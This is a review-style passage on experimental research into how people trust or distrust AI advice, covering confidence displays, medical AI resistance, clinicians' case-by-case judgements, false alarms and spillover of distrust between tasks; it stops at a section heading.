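Outside the laboratory, contradictory answers may be wrong more often than consistent ones. Suppose that 70 out of 100 contradictory answers are wrong, and that a contradiction still reduces agreement by 23 percentage points. People would then avoid about 16 mistakes and make about 7 new ones. If only 30 of the 100 were wrong, they would avoid about 7 mistakes and make about 16 new ones. For questions with two possible answers, a visible contradiction therefore helps only if contradictory answers are wrong more than half the time. Kim and colleagues studied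 contradictions only in wrong answers, where any drop in reliance is an improvement, so their result doesn't show how contradictions affect overall accuracy.

This threshold applies to people who respond to doubt by switching to the other answer. Someone who looks up the facts can benefit from a contradiction even if the original answer was right. Participants wrote nearly twice as many follow-up questions after contradictory answers, but Theta never replied to them. A real chatbot might have cleared up the confusion or made it worse.

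The questions were also unusually deceptive. People agreed with Theta on 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, perhaps because the wrong answers matched what they already believed. Overall, they did slightly worse than chance. On a more familiar subject, people might be better at telling which of two contradictory statements to believe.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a general message about language models changes how people respond to particular answers. Before the questions, some participants watched a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. None of the videos significantly changed how often people agreed with Theta overall. But those who saw the machine video agreed with only 57% of contradictory answers, compared with 87% of consistent ones, a bigger gap than in the other groups. Learning how a language model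 works may therefore make people more selective without making them distrust it in general. By contrast, the sceptical instruction in Peters and Scharlau's experiments seemed to make people reject more good advice. The machine video didn't clearly lead to better decisions, though, because the contradictions people noticed didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

### Telling users how sure the AI is

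A confidence display gives people a reason to doubt some answers more than others without having to look for inconsistencies. It may be a number, such as "90% sure", or a phrase. The numbers are well calibrated if about 90% of the answers labeled 90% are correct, about 60% of those labeled 60% are correct, and so on.

In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case, but this alone did not lead to better decisions. People also needed to know something the AI didn't, so that they could outperform it on cases where it was unsure.

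Phrases that express uncertainty can also affect how much people rely on an AI, depending on the wording. For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and other colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI began an answer with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often, and gave more accurate answers themselves. They seem to have improved mainly by accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Lower trust went with better decisions more clearly in this study than in Chen and colleagues'.

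In a review of research on language models, Kim and colleagues report that only some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on AI appropriately. They also mention that participants in an experiment on uncertain answers from an AI search engine rarely clicked the links to its sources. A warning is less useful if people respond by guessing, so *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on how finely a display should divide up uncertainty, recorded whether people agreed with the AI and whether they followed links or searched the internet.

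A long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so a single score for the whole answer would not show the reader which sentence to check. To help design a better display, *U-Lens* (2026) asked 12 people to highlight the parts of long answers that seemed uncertain and to explain what had made them suspicious.

All these displays depend on the AI accurately estimating how likely its answers are to be right. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when those estimates are misleading. Participants saw an AI's answers and its confidence in them, then bet money on whether each answer was right. Even a few answers with misleading confidence damaged participants' trust and their results, and trust recovered very slowly. High-confidence wrong answers and low-confidence right ones both did harm,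 but in different ways.

One confident error should not have this effect on its own, because an AI that is right about 90% of the answers it labels 90% will still be wrong about one in ten of them. But if three out of five such answers are wrong, the label is almost certainly misleading, since that many errors would occur less than 1% of the time if the label were accurate. The user can then no longer use the display to separate good advice from bad, and has to rely on the AI's average accuracy instead. A sharp drop in trust is reasonable, and so is some delay before it recovers, because a few right answers are weak evidence that the label has become reliable.

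### Failing at something easy

Language models can also surprise people by failing at tasks that seem simple and succeeding at ones that seem hard. If people expect an AI to find the same tasks difficult as they do, a mistake on an easy task should make it seem less predictable than a mistake on a hard one, and should discourage them more from relying on it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this on 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026).

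Participants first saw an AI attempt to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, it failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. For each new diagram, participants then stated the most they would pay to use the AI, knowing that they would receive 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly. The procedure rewarded them for stating the true amount.

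People bid less after seeing more errors. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. These averages don't show whether people bid less on the kind of diagram the AI had failed at.

The bids also changed much less than the AI's performance. The success rate people had just seen fell from 90% to 50%, but if they bid exactly what they expected to win, their bids of 27 and 21 cents mean they gave the AI a 54% and a 42% chance of success. The general level of the bids seems to have depended on more than the AI's record. People may have bid cautiously to avoid losing money, or doubted that they could write good instructions themselves.

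Errors on easy tasks lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be slightly more than errors on hard tasks did. People who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so another experiment needs to confirm it.

The errors were equally easy to foresee in both groups, so the experiment doesn't show that unpredictable errors are harmless. An AI that always fails at simple diagrams is odd, but a person who has noticed this can predict its errors as well as those of an AI that always fails at complex diagrams. Anthis and colleagues similarly distinguish how well an AI's abilities match people's expectations from how clearly people can see what those abilities are, and suggest that clarity may matter more. For example, a calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely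 on it because they know what it can do.

To test this idea, they propose scattering the errors at random or linking them to something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in a label. This would return to the question Bansal and colleagues began with in 2019, but with a generative AI. Few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) observes.

### When the outcome itself is unpredictable

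People may also refuse good advice because nobody could predict the outcome reliably. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Participants' pay depended on the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. Anthis and colleagues describe this as penalising an algorithm more harshly than a human adviser for mistakes. They also note that in other studies, people preferred algorithms to human judgement.

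The 2015 experiments varied whether people saw the model's errors, not whether those errors were foreseeable. Some errors were unavoidable, since nobody can tell from an application exactly how a student will do. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) examined this uncertainty in nine studies with 4,820 participants, reported in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*. They found that people were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict.

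Their explanation is that a small error in an otherwise perfect forecast bothers people more than the same amount of error added to a forecast that is already far off. Suppose a program's forecasts of how long patients will stay in hospital are always wrong by three days, while a doctor's are exactly right half the time and wrong by seven days the other half. The program's average error is smaller, at 3 days against the doctor's 3.5. But if people's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, their average displeasure is 1.73 with the program and 1.32 with the doctor, so they will prefer the doctor, giving up some accuracy for a chance of a perfect answer.

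This result complicates the idea that unpredictability puts people off. The doctor in this example is the less predictable adviser, because nobody knows in advance which forecasts will be off by seven days. Dietvorst and Bharti found that, all else being equal, people preferred the method whose performance varied more. But in Bansal and colleagues' game, answers were either right or wrong and unexpected errors were heavily penalized, so players had nothing to gain from an erratic AI. Whether people mind unpredictable errors may therefore depend on how much they hope to gain from an occasional very good answer.

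The source of the unpredictability also matters, because different sources need different remedies. If a language model keeps changing its answer to a logic puzzle that has a settled answer, its makers could make it more consistent. A forecasting program may give the same estimate every time and still be wrong about many patients, because their recovery depends on things that nobody knows yet. Greater consistency would not help that program's users, who would need to know how accurate any forecast could be. The two systems can look much the same to someone who sees only their mistakes. A nurse could begin to find the source by entering the same patient's details twice, because a changed answer would show that at least some of the randomness is in the program.

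## Experiments on high-stakes decisions in medicine and security

In most of the experiments that varied an AI's predictability, a wrong decision cost people a few cents. Patients, clinicians and military operators have far more to lose, so they might examine each recommendation more closely or refuse AI altogether. Researchers can't put anyone in danger to test this, so they usually ask people to imagine the patient or the threat. Few of these experiments measure general and case-specific distrust in the same people, but one recorded clinicians' trust in AI as a whole and then their trust in 21 separate recommendations.

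### Patients who don't feel average

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found in a series of experiments that members of the public were less likely to use a health service, and would pay less for it, if the provider was an AI instead of a human. In five of the experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI and the human were equally accurate.

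Their explanation is "uniqueness neglect", the belief that an AI is less able than a human to account for a person's own characteristics and circumstances. Healthcare IT News' *Despite diagnostic advances, patients still wary of AI* reports that Longoni and Morewedge wrote elsewhere that people see AI care as "suited to treat an average patient". This is a general belief about AI, but it makes people doubt the particular advice they receive. A patient can accept that an AI is right about 90% of patients and still not know whether it is right in their own case.

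Most patients can't be right about this, however. Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose 90% of patients correctly, and the doctor is equally accurate for everyone. If the AI gets only 70% right among the fifth of patients who are unusual, it must get 95% right among the rest. Four out of five patients would then do better with the AI. Preferring the doctor makes sense only for patients who have good reason to think they are unusual.

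Longoni and colleagues supported their explanation in three ways. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, suggested that people were reluctant to use an AI provider because they expected it to neglect what made them unique. That isn't strong evidence on its own, because someone who already dislikes medical AI may agree with any criticism of it. The researchers also varied the situation, and resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised, when people were choosing for somebody else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. A doctor may reassure people for other reasons, though, such as being there to catch mistakes.

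*Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) disputed how strong the resistance was. It reanalysed three of the experiments, in which participants compared two providers on a scale from 1 to 7. Provider X was always human, and provider Y was either an AI or another human. A score above 4 meant participants preferred Y. These are the average scores when Y was an AI with a better record than X.

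| Service | AI slightly better | AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Assessing a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

People preferred the AI in all six comparisons, and accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as whether Y was an AI or a human. The original paper had stressed a different comparison, in which a better record persuaded people less when it belonged to an AI than when it belonged to a second human. Both findings are correct. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that people resist medical AI when everything else is equal, but that other considerations can outweigh this resistance. Pezzo and Beckstead welcomed the clarification but warned that other researchers might still cite the experiments as proof that accuracy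 makes no difference.

Accuracy also mattered in most later experiments. In one that NEJM Clinician describes, 3,000 American adults compared imaginary visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash. Accuracy mattered more than any other feature of the visit, and the presence of a clinician made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026). In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of consultations before surgery, however, patients preferred a doctor with poorer information to an AI with much better information. Choosing the AI meant giving up contact with a doctor, which patients may value for its own sake.

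The evidence that personalisation helps is also hard to interpret. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, an American experiment, 52.9% of participants chose a human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. Telling people that the AI was more accurate than specialists multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48, and describing a personalised service multiplied them by 1.27. For someone with a 45% chance of choosing the AI clinic, the first would raise that chance to about 55% and the second to about 51%. The personalised service included a 45-minute interview and staff who listened carefully, so people may have wanted the human attention rather than a more adaptable AI.

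In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) measured uniqueness neglect directly. In their first experiment, 489 people in Germany imagined four appointments with an eye doctor. Depending on the group, the doctor used no AI, an AI that highlighted features in images of the eye, or an AI that also suggested a diagnosis. After each appointment, participants rated statements such as "This medical provider would not take my unique circumstances into account" from 1 to 7.

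Average concern about neglect was 2.96 with no AI, 2.93 with the highlighting AI and 3.24 with the diagnosing AI. So concern rose only with the AI that took over part of the doctor's judgement. The increase was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when Schaffernak and colleagues included the participants who had misidentified what the AI did. People also weren't significantly less willing to follow the doctor's advice.

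A second experiment, with 570 people, found a clearer effect. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, concern about neglect was 0.67 points higher with the diagnosing AI than with the highlighting AI, and willingness to follow the advice was about half a point lower. When the doctor formed an independent view before seeing the AI's output, the gap in concern shrank to 0.18 points. Some participants in the first experiment had asked for this order so that a wrong suggestion would not influence the doctor. The participants never learned what the AI had suggested or whether the doctor agreed, so their doubts were about the procedure, not a particular diagnosis.

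A doctor's involvement doesn't always remove resistance to AI advice. In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, people trusted a doctor with an AI less than a doctor alone, and an AI alone least of all. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, a pair of experiments with 2,280 participants, people thought identical advice was less reliable when it was labelled as coming from an AI, or from an AI and a doctor, than when it was labelled as coming from a doctor alone. "A doctor with AI" can mean a doctor who uses it to check an image or one who repeats its diagnosis, and people may have imagined the latter.

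People may not resist AI advice at all when it isn't labeled as coming from AI. PsyPost reports a study in which participants could not tell AI answers to medical questions from doctors' answers. They liked accurate AI answers best and rated inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors' answers. Members of the public who can't judge the content of medical advice have to go by its source or style, while clinicians can look for mistakes in the advice itself.

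### Clinicians' trust in AI and in 21 recommendations

In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, accepted half of an AI's wrong recommendations. The experiment can also test whether general trust in AI predicts trust in a particular recommendation. Before seeing any cases, the clinicians rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted AI, how transparent they found its recommendations, and how likely they were to act on one. They then answered the same three questions about the recommendation for each of their 21 fictional patients. Choudhury and colleagues averaged the three answers to get trust scores for AI in general and for particular recommendations.

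The clinicians also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with the statement "I would like to use AI in my clinical practice". After each case, they found out whether the AI had been correct. They gained 10 points for accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, and lost 10 for doing the opposite.

The table shows how much each factor changed trust in a single recommendation when the others stayed the same. Each range contains the values that fit the data reasonably well.

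| Factor | Change in trust (scale of 1 to 7) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation was wrong | −0.772 | −1.036 to −0.507 |
| The clinician found the case at least moderately difficult | −0.474 | −0.648 to −0.301 |
| One point more intention to use AI | +0.391 | 0.110 to 0.672 |
| One point more baseline trust in AI | +0.072 | −0.114 to 0.259 |
| Each further case | −0.027 | −0.048 to −0.005 |

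Baseline trust made little difference. The statistical model predicts that a clinician whose baseline trust was 6 would trust each recommendation only 0.2 points more than one whose baseline trust was 3. But the study was too small to rule out an important effect. At the top of the confidence interval, the difference would be almost 0.8 points, as large as the difference in trust between right and wrong advice.

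Intention to use AI did predict trust. Clinicians who agreed that they would like to use AI rated their trust in each recommendation about 0.8 points higher than otherwise similar clinicians who disagreed. Intention is also a general attitude, so general attitudes do seem to matter. Trust and intention probably overlap, and because the model included both, the figure for baseline trust shows only what it adds once intention is known. Choudhury and colleagues suggest why the two might differ. Some clinicians may trust AI but not want to use it because of worries about workflow or accountability, while others may be happy to use it without expecting every recommendation to be right. The result for intention is also uncertain, since it was clear in only one of the two sets of 21 cases.

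The clearest sign of case-specific doubt came at the fifth case, when the AI was wrong for the first time. The clinicians knew it had been right about the first four patients. Among those who saw one set of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 for the fourth recommendation to 3.56 for the fifth. They gave the fifth rating before anyone told them the advice was wrong, so something about the case or the advice must have made them suspicious. Even so, 28 of the 68 clinicians accepted the advice.

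The AI's record affected overall trust in the system much less. The AI was wrong in most cases, and the clinicians received feedback after each one. Yet their trust fell by only about 1.1 points from the first case to the last in one set, after allowing for differences between the cases, and did not fall at all in the other. At case 17, when the AI was right again, 53 of the 68 clinicians still accepted its advice. They seem to have kept judging the advice case by case instead of rejecting the system altogether.

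Judging each case individually was reasonable. The clinicians made the right decision in 66% of cases, counting missing answers as rejections. Accepting everything would have been right in 48% of cases, and rejecting everything in 52%.

Clinicians trusted advice less on difficult cases, as the table shows, and a further analysis found that the gap in their trust between right and wrong advice was also about 0.3 points smaller. If this is correct, difficulty made them less able to tell right advice from wrong, and case-specific doubt works worst where they most need help. The gap was larger among more experienced and more self-confident clinicians. There was no clear sign that baseline trust or intention to use AI changed it, which would fit the idea that a general attitude raises or lowers trust in all advice alike. However, Choudhury and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory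 because they tested many of them on only 68 people.

### What the clinicians' answers can't settle

The AI was right about only 10 of the 21 patients. A hospital probably wouldn't keep such a system, and clinicians who use a more accurate one may become less alert because they rarely see it fail. The experiment's acceptance rates therefore can't serve as estimates for an AI that is right 95% of the time.

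Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing decisions as rejections, reasoning that anyone who trusted the advice enough would have accepted it in time. All 50 came from the group that had 45 seconds per case, and a clinician who missed the limit may have been slow or undecided. Excluding the missing decisions raises acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 52% and lowers rejection of right advice from 16% to 13%. The clinicians still answered the trust questions in those 50 cases, so the researchers could check whether these ratings resemble the ones clinicians gave to advice they rejected.

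The trust score also partly measures intended reliance, because one of its three questions is about how likely the clinician is to act on the advice. A nurse who doubts a diagnosis but would follow it because she has no time to check would get a middling score, as would a colleague who is moderately confident in the diagnosis. Clinicians also rated the advice after deciding whether to accept it, on the same screen, so they may have adjusted their ratings to match their decisions.

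Some of the apparent effect of wrong advice may come from differences between the cases. The researchers did not randomly choose which patients would receive wrong recommendations, so those patients may have had more confusing symptoms. Clinicians also rated each case's difficulty after seeing the AI's advice, so a case may have seemed harder because the advice didn't fit.

The task was also unlike most of the participants' work, because nurses don't usually make these diagnoses alone. GPT-4 drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook, and a single physician approved them. Participants came from a paid online panel that did not check their professional licences.

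### Do general attitudes predict acceptance?

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about baseline attitudes. The review examined 45 studies in which at least 30 health professionals used AI advice. It concludes that clinicians' attitudes to AI consistently predict whether they accept its recommendations, a pattern it reports in 10 of 11 studies.

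That figure is hard to reconstruct from the findings the review describes. The 11 studies assessed attitudes in three ways, and one of them appears in two rows of this table.

| What the studies assessed | Number of studies | Findings on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 4 | In two, clinicians with more negative attitudes agreed with AI less; in one, attitudes made no difference |
| Confidence in one's own ability | 5 | In two, less confident clinicians switched to the AI's answer more; in one, more confident clinicians followed less wrong advice |
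| Response to AI advice compared with human advice | 3 | In two, clinicians accepted advice more when told it came from a human |

In discussing attitudes to AI, the review cites four studies that support its conclusion and one that contradicts it. Adding the three studies on confidence brings the number in support to seven, which is still fewer than ten, and self-confidence is different from distrust of AI.

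The two studies that compared AI advice with human advice provide only indirect evidence. They show that the average clinician prefers human advice, but not that clinicians who think badly of AI accept less of its advice than those who think well of it. The remaining two studies measured clinicians' attitudes to AI and found a link with agreement. One of them, which Choudhury and colleagues also discuss, tested 223 dermatologists, who relied more on right than on wrong advice but mostly on themselves.

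The review and the experiment conflict less than they seem to. Jackson and colleagues group several attitudes into one category, and Choudhury and colleagues' question about wanting to use AI would have fitted in it. On that reading, the experiment supports the review, because one general attitude did predict trust. The review's conclusion is also about accepting advice, whereas the experiment tested whether attitudes predicted trust scores, not decisions to accept or reject advice.

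A general attitude and a case-specific doubt can also both affect whether people accept advice. Suppose one nurse accepts 80% of an AI's right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones, while a more sceptical colleague accepts 60% and 30%. Their general attitudes would predict which of them accepts more advice but not which recommendations either nurse rejects, because both are 30 percentage points less likely to accept wrong advice than right advice.

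Whether the sceptical nurse makes better decisions depends on how often the AI is right. If 90 of 100 recommendations are correct, she rejects 18 more correct ones than her colleague and only 2 more incorrect ones. None of the studies in the review tested whether clinicians' baseline attitudes affected their performance with AI. The review gives some reason to think that general distrust makes clinicians accept less advice, but no direct evidence about whether they make more correct decisions.

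The findings about the advice itself were more consistent. Clinicians in these studies generally agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, and rated them as less useful. Wrong advice still lowered their performance in 9 of 10 studies. In two studies, experts were less likely than other clinicians to follow wrong advice. Experts were also less trusting in general, but their greater knowledge is a more likely reason than distrust for their resistance to wrong advice. They need the AI less and have a better chance of spotting its mistakes.

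### Explaining one decision or the whole model

If distrust is about a particular recommendation, explaining that recommendation (a local explanation) should help more than describing the model (a global explanation). Jackson and colleagues found two studies that compared these approaches. Local explanations improved clinicians' performance in a study of chest X-rays and made clinicians agree with the AI more often in a study of ear, nose and throat medicine.

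Only the X-ray result shows a benefit, since the extra advice clinicians accepted in the other study may have been wrong. In three of the review's studies, including the X-ray study, some kinds of explanation did more harm when the AI was wrong because they made its bad advice more convincing. A doctor who sees a highlighted shadow on an X-ray may realise that it is only a rib, or may take the highlighting as evidence of disease.

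The wider evidence on explanations is just as mixed. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. Explanations raised trust or similar attitudes in four studies, lowered them in three and made no difference in three. In two of the studies where trust fell, the AI was explaining wrong advice, so the drop in trust was desirable. In another study, clinicians trusted an AI more when they were shown how well it performed overall.

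### A false alarm at the wrong moment

In security work, an operator may see a long series of correct classifications and then one serious mistake. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 364 people looked at 14 images with an AI's classifications. Some imagined that they were military operators looking for security risks, and others that they were moderators protecting children from harmful content on social media.

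The AI made one mistake for most participants and none for the rest. The mistake was always a false alarm about something harmless. It was either severe or mild, and came first, last or at a random point. Another 117 people had rated the images beforehand so the researchers could tell which false alarms seemed severe. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

Average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. One participant commented, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last.

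Everyone who saw a mistake used an AI that was right 13 times out of 14, so differences in its accuracy can't explain these results. It makes sense to consider how severe a mistake is, but the effect of timing is harder to justify. If the AI's ability hasn't changed, a mistake on the last image is no stronger evidence about it than a mistake on the first. But users can't be sure of that, and a late mistake might be the first sign that something has gone wrong. Another possible explanation, which Freel and colleagues give, is that people remember best what they saw last.

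Participants gave these ratings after the task, for the system as a whole. They did not rate their trust in each classification, and the study did not record whether they would have overruled the AI. A lower rating could mean that someone would ignore all its alarms, or that they would check alarms about a particular kind of object. Participants' comments suggest that many would check, since a recurring wish was for a human to review the AI's decisions.

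The study doesn't show that errors reduce trust more when the stakes are higher. The military and social media settings did not differ significantly overall. All the significant differences between individual groups were in the military setting, but that doesn't prove that the two settings differ. Compared with matching groups that saw no mistake, a severe mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points among people who imagined being military operators and by 0.55 among those who imagined being moderators. With about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, that 0.3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

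When Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no mistakes, severity and timing still had significant effects, but the evidence that a severe mistake was especially damaging at the end weakened.

### Stakes or subject matter?

To find out how stakes affect trust, researchers would have to change only how serious the consequences of a mistake are. Most experiments instead compare two fields or two situations that also differ in many other ways.

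Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot while a technician worked alone or with an AI, and compared the results with data from 157 people in an earlier experiment on academic advice. In both fields, the human expert's mistakes lowered people's opinions of the expert, with no systematic difference between the fields, and had little effect on trust in the AI that corrected them. A missed blood clot is far more serious than a badly chosen course, but the experiments also differed in format, with a video in the medical one and an interactive program in the earlier one. In both, only the human expert made mistakes.

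In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, people adjusted their answers towards an AI's predictions more in a medical task than in a sports task. If high stakes made people refuse AI, we would expect the opposite. However, participants could earn the same amount in both tasks, so their own stakes were equal. They may have followed the AI more in the medical task because they knew less about medicine than about sport.

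| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Effect on trust or reliance | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freel and colleagues | Military security and social media | No significant overall difference | The images and the participants' roles |
| Freel and colleagues | Severe and mild false alarms | Less trust after severe ones | The images the AI got wrong |
| Schaffernak and colleagues | Four eye appointments, including an emergency and a routine screening | The type of AI had similar effects in all four | Symptoms, tests and treatments |
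| Kim, Daneshi and colleagues | A medical scan and academic advice | Human mistakes had similar effects in both | The form of the experiment |
| *Algorithm, expert, or both?* | Medical and sports predictions | More reliance on AI in medicine | What participants knew about the subject |

The comparison of severe and mild false alarms comes closest to isolating the effect of the stakes, since the task and the AI's accuracy stayed the same. But the severe and mild mistakes involved different pictures. If the AI flagged an obviously harmless object as a serious threat, people may have trusted it less because the mistake seemed stupid or hard to foresee, not because it could have led to deaths.

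A cleaner experiment could give all the nurses the same dosing program, with the same errors, and vary only the consequences of a wrong dose. Half of the nurses would be told that the patient would need an extra blood test, and the rest that the patient could bleed to death. If high stakes make people distrust AI in general, the second group should reject more doses, both correct and wrong. If high stakes make people attend more closely to each case, that group should mainly reject more of the wrong doses. The result would still need to be confirmed in the nurses' actual work, because they would know that the patients in the experiment weren't real.

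The stakes can also vary between recommendations from the same system. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI when it gave them good news, such as that their symptoms needed no medical care. That caution makes sense if a missed illness would be worse for them than an unnecessary appointment. A general distrust of AI can't explain the difference by itself, because it would make people doubt bad news as well.

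## Experiments on how one failure spreads to wider distrust

A mistake can lower people's trust in things that had no part in it. Suppose a nurse catches a dosing program recommending too much blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys. She might then doubt its doses for other kidney patients, all of its doses, the ward's other programs, or AI in general. This spread of distrust, called *spillover*, is one way case-specific distrust could become general.

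### When one failure is evidence about another system

Spillover can be reasonable. Suppose the nurse knows that program A has a flaw and wonders about program B. Let *s* be the probability that B shares whatever went wrong with A, for instance because both run on the same model. Let *r* be the probability that an unrelated program has a flaw of this kind. Then

chance that B is flawed = *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*.

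If *r* is 10% and the programs certainly run on the same model, the probability that B has the flaw is 100%. With the same *r*, it is 55% if there is an even chance that they share a model, and 10% if they have nothing in common, the same as before she heard about A.

She can still learn something about *r* from a failure in an unrelated program. Suppose she thought it equally likely that 10% or 30% of programs are flawed, so she expected 20%. After she finds one flawed program, the higher figure is three times as likely as the lower one, and her expectation rises to 25%, a much smaller change than a shared model would justify.

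The same reasoning applies to two tasks for one AI, or two instruments on one aircraft. However, users can rarely see what two systems have in common. Many AI products run on models from a few companies, but their names and interfaces may not show this.

### From one answer to other tasks

The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment carried little distrust over from one case to the next, even though the AI was often wrong. But all the cases were diagnoses. A language model does many kinds of work, so its users have to guess from a few answers what else it can do.

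Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks used to test language models, in subjects including law and arithmetic.

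For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. To find pairs that would change people's minds, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the responses. It predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's belief about another question 46% of the time, and a right answer 32% of the time. Mistakes on easy questions seemed to have more effect. For example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would barely affect what people expected in chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to change their expectations.

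These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they can fail with a language model. One model solved a puzzle about soccer players swapping positions, then failed another with almost the same wording. People who had seen it solve the first puzzle had become more confident that it would solve the second.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs matched what each model got right. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. For a user who must be 99% sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest, 0.392. They conclude that when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them.

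That conclusion needs some qualification because the scores at the 99% level are very close together. A model also gets no credit for making fewer mistakes, since the researchers divide its score by the best one it could have achieved. At that level, the score mostly reflects how much people would doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. People would apparently be slightly more confident in GPT-4's mistakes than in Alpaca's, but GPT-4 would make fewer. Nobody in the study chose tasks for a model, because the small language model supplied the beliefs. The danger in the study is also over-reliance, in which people become too confident about other questions after seeing a model succeed.

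The eight models are now old, and current ones would get far more of these questions right. In later laboratory experiments, reported in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people treated an AI's failure at something humans find easy as strong evidence that it was bad overall. The researchers also ran a field experiment with an AI that gives parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, those less similar, in human terms, to what people expected significantly reduced trust.

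Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in people's bids to use a diagram-drawing AI, perhaps because the pattern of errors was easy to see. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, and participants then got a summary of the results, so they had less need to guess where else the AI would fail.

People may generalise badly about AI because they apply what they know about other people. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than a generative AI's.

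### Expecting an AI to be equally good at everything

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people expect an AI that is strong or weak in one area to be similarly strong or weak in others. Its 203 participants each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems whose scores on each topic were close to those of the human partners. Two-thirds of the participants learned the real scores after each set.

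Without this feedback, people expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they had themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. With feedback, they noticed that their partner was better at some topics than others. But they still saw an AI's abilities as much more closely linked than a person's, even though AI and human partners varied almost equally between topics.

The error was clearest with AI partners that scored badly. After the first round, people lowered their estimates by similar amounts on all four topics. On average, they had already underestimated the AI at maths and video games, so its poor results on other topics made those estimates even less accurate. By the end, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average.

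A nurse who reasoned this way would respond to a bad dose recommended for a kidney patient by trusting the program a little less for everyone. She would then reject more good doses for ordinary patients and still accept too many bad ones for kidney patients. Kelly and colleagues' participants did not accept or reject advice, but they earned a bonus for estimating their partner's scores accurately, so they had a reason to judge each topic separately.

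Some spillover between tasks is still justified, because the same AI performs them all. To find out how much is justified, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares people's changes of belief with those that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would produce. Trust ratings don't allow this comparison, since no formula gives the correct rating after a mistake.

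### From one component to its neighbours

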